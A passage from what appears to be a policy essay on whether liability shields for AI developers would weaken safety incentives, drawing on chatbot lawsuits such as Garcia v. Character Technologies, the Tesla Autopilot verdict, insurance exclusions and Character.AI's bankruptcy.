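The lack of rulings may be partly because the defence does so little to help companies. A victim of identity theft often can't prove which company's breach exposed the data, and most large breach cases settle. A breach usually affects people in several states, and Ohio's defence does not cover claims for breach of contract. Deciding whether a security programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework may also require experts and a trial, so the defence won't necessarily end a case early.

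If so, Ohio lifted a light burden and probably sacrificed little safety. It may also have given firms little reason to improve. A law that copied Ohio's wording but applied it to car crashes would lift a much heavier burden.

### How much AI developers stand to lose in court

*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to testing that liability. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. A ruling that the First Amendment protected the output might have given developers broad protection without a new statute.

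The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, and the case ended in October without a trial. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month. The terms of the *Garcia* settlement are not in the court file, so other developers can't use them to estimate how much a similar case would cost.

The threat may still have changed what the company did. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). But parents and lawmakers were also criticising the company, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuits alone.

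The next round of cases is larger. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and it describes five new private complaints. Moen notes that the state suits rely on consumer protection law. Ball's proposed shield would not stop them, because it leaves that law in place. Section 230, the old immunity for online platforms, also seems unlikely to help developers much. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected it for chatbots.

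Claimants will often struggle to prove cause. A family whose child died by suicide must show that the death would not have happened without the chatbot's defects, and the company can point to everything else that was going wrong in the child's life. Transcripts of what the chatbot told the child may help the family, but the victims of the bank fraud would probably have none.

Cause is much easier to prove after a car crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and the driver the rest. It valued the losses of the woman's family and her injured companion at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Such an award can exceed the whole harm from one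 crash, which partly makes up for other crashes where the company pays nothing. A liability shield for driving software would remove a threat that developers have good reason to take seriously.

Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses that exclude injuries connected with generative AI from general business cover. A large developer without cover pays for its own mistakes, which gives it more reason to prevent them. A small one may go bankrupt, leaving its victims with less than an insurer would have paid. Rogers suggests that small device makers should have to carry insurance, so that an insurer would have a reason to supervise them. The same rule would work for AI start-ups only if insurers would sell them cover.

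A company with a well-known product may have little money to pay for the harm it causes. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million for its assets. A firm worth $20 million can lose at most a fifth of the cost of a $100 million accident. In the worked example, a developer in that position did no safety work until it was offered immunity for documented controls.

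A wealthier defendant can change that calculation. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character Technologies that also brought the start-up's founders back to Google, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Garcia also sued Google, which argued that it had only invested in the company and supplied services to it, but the judge refused to dismiss the remaining claims against Google. If courts hold large backers responsible, those backers will have a reason to check the safety of the start-ups they support. An immunity that covered them would remove that reason.

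Immunity would probably reduce safety most at developers such as Google and OpenAI, which can pay for most injuries, and in products such as driving software. Elsewhere it would reduce safety less, but victims would still lose whatever chance of compensation they had.

A few verdicts against chatbot companies could make liability much stronger, and a ruling that their output is protected speech could make it much weaker. This uncertainty supports Weil and Arnold's warning that a safe harbour is a risky bet. Michigan took 28 years to repeal its legal immunity for drug makers, so a legislature that wants to try something similar for AI firms should give it an expiry date.
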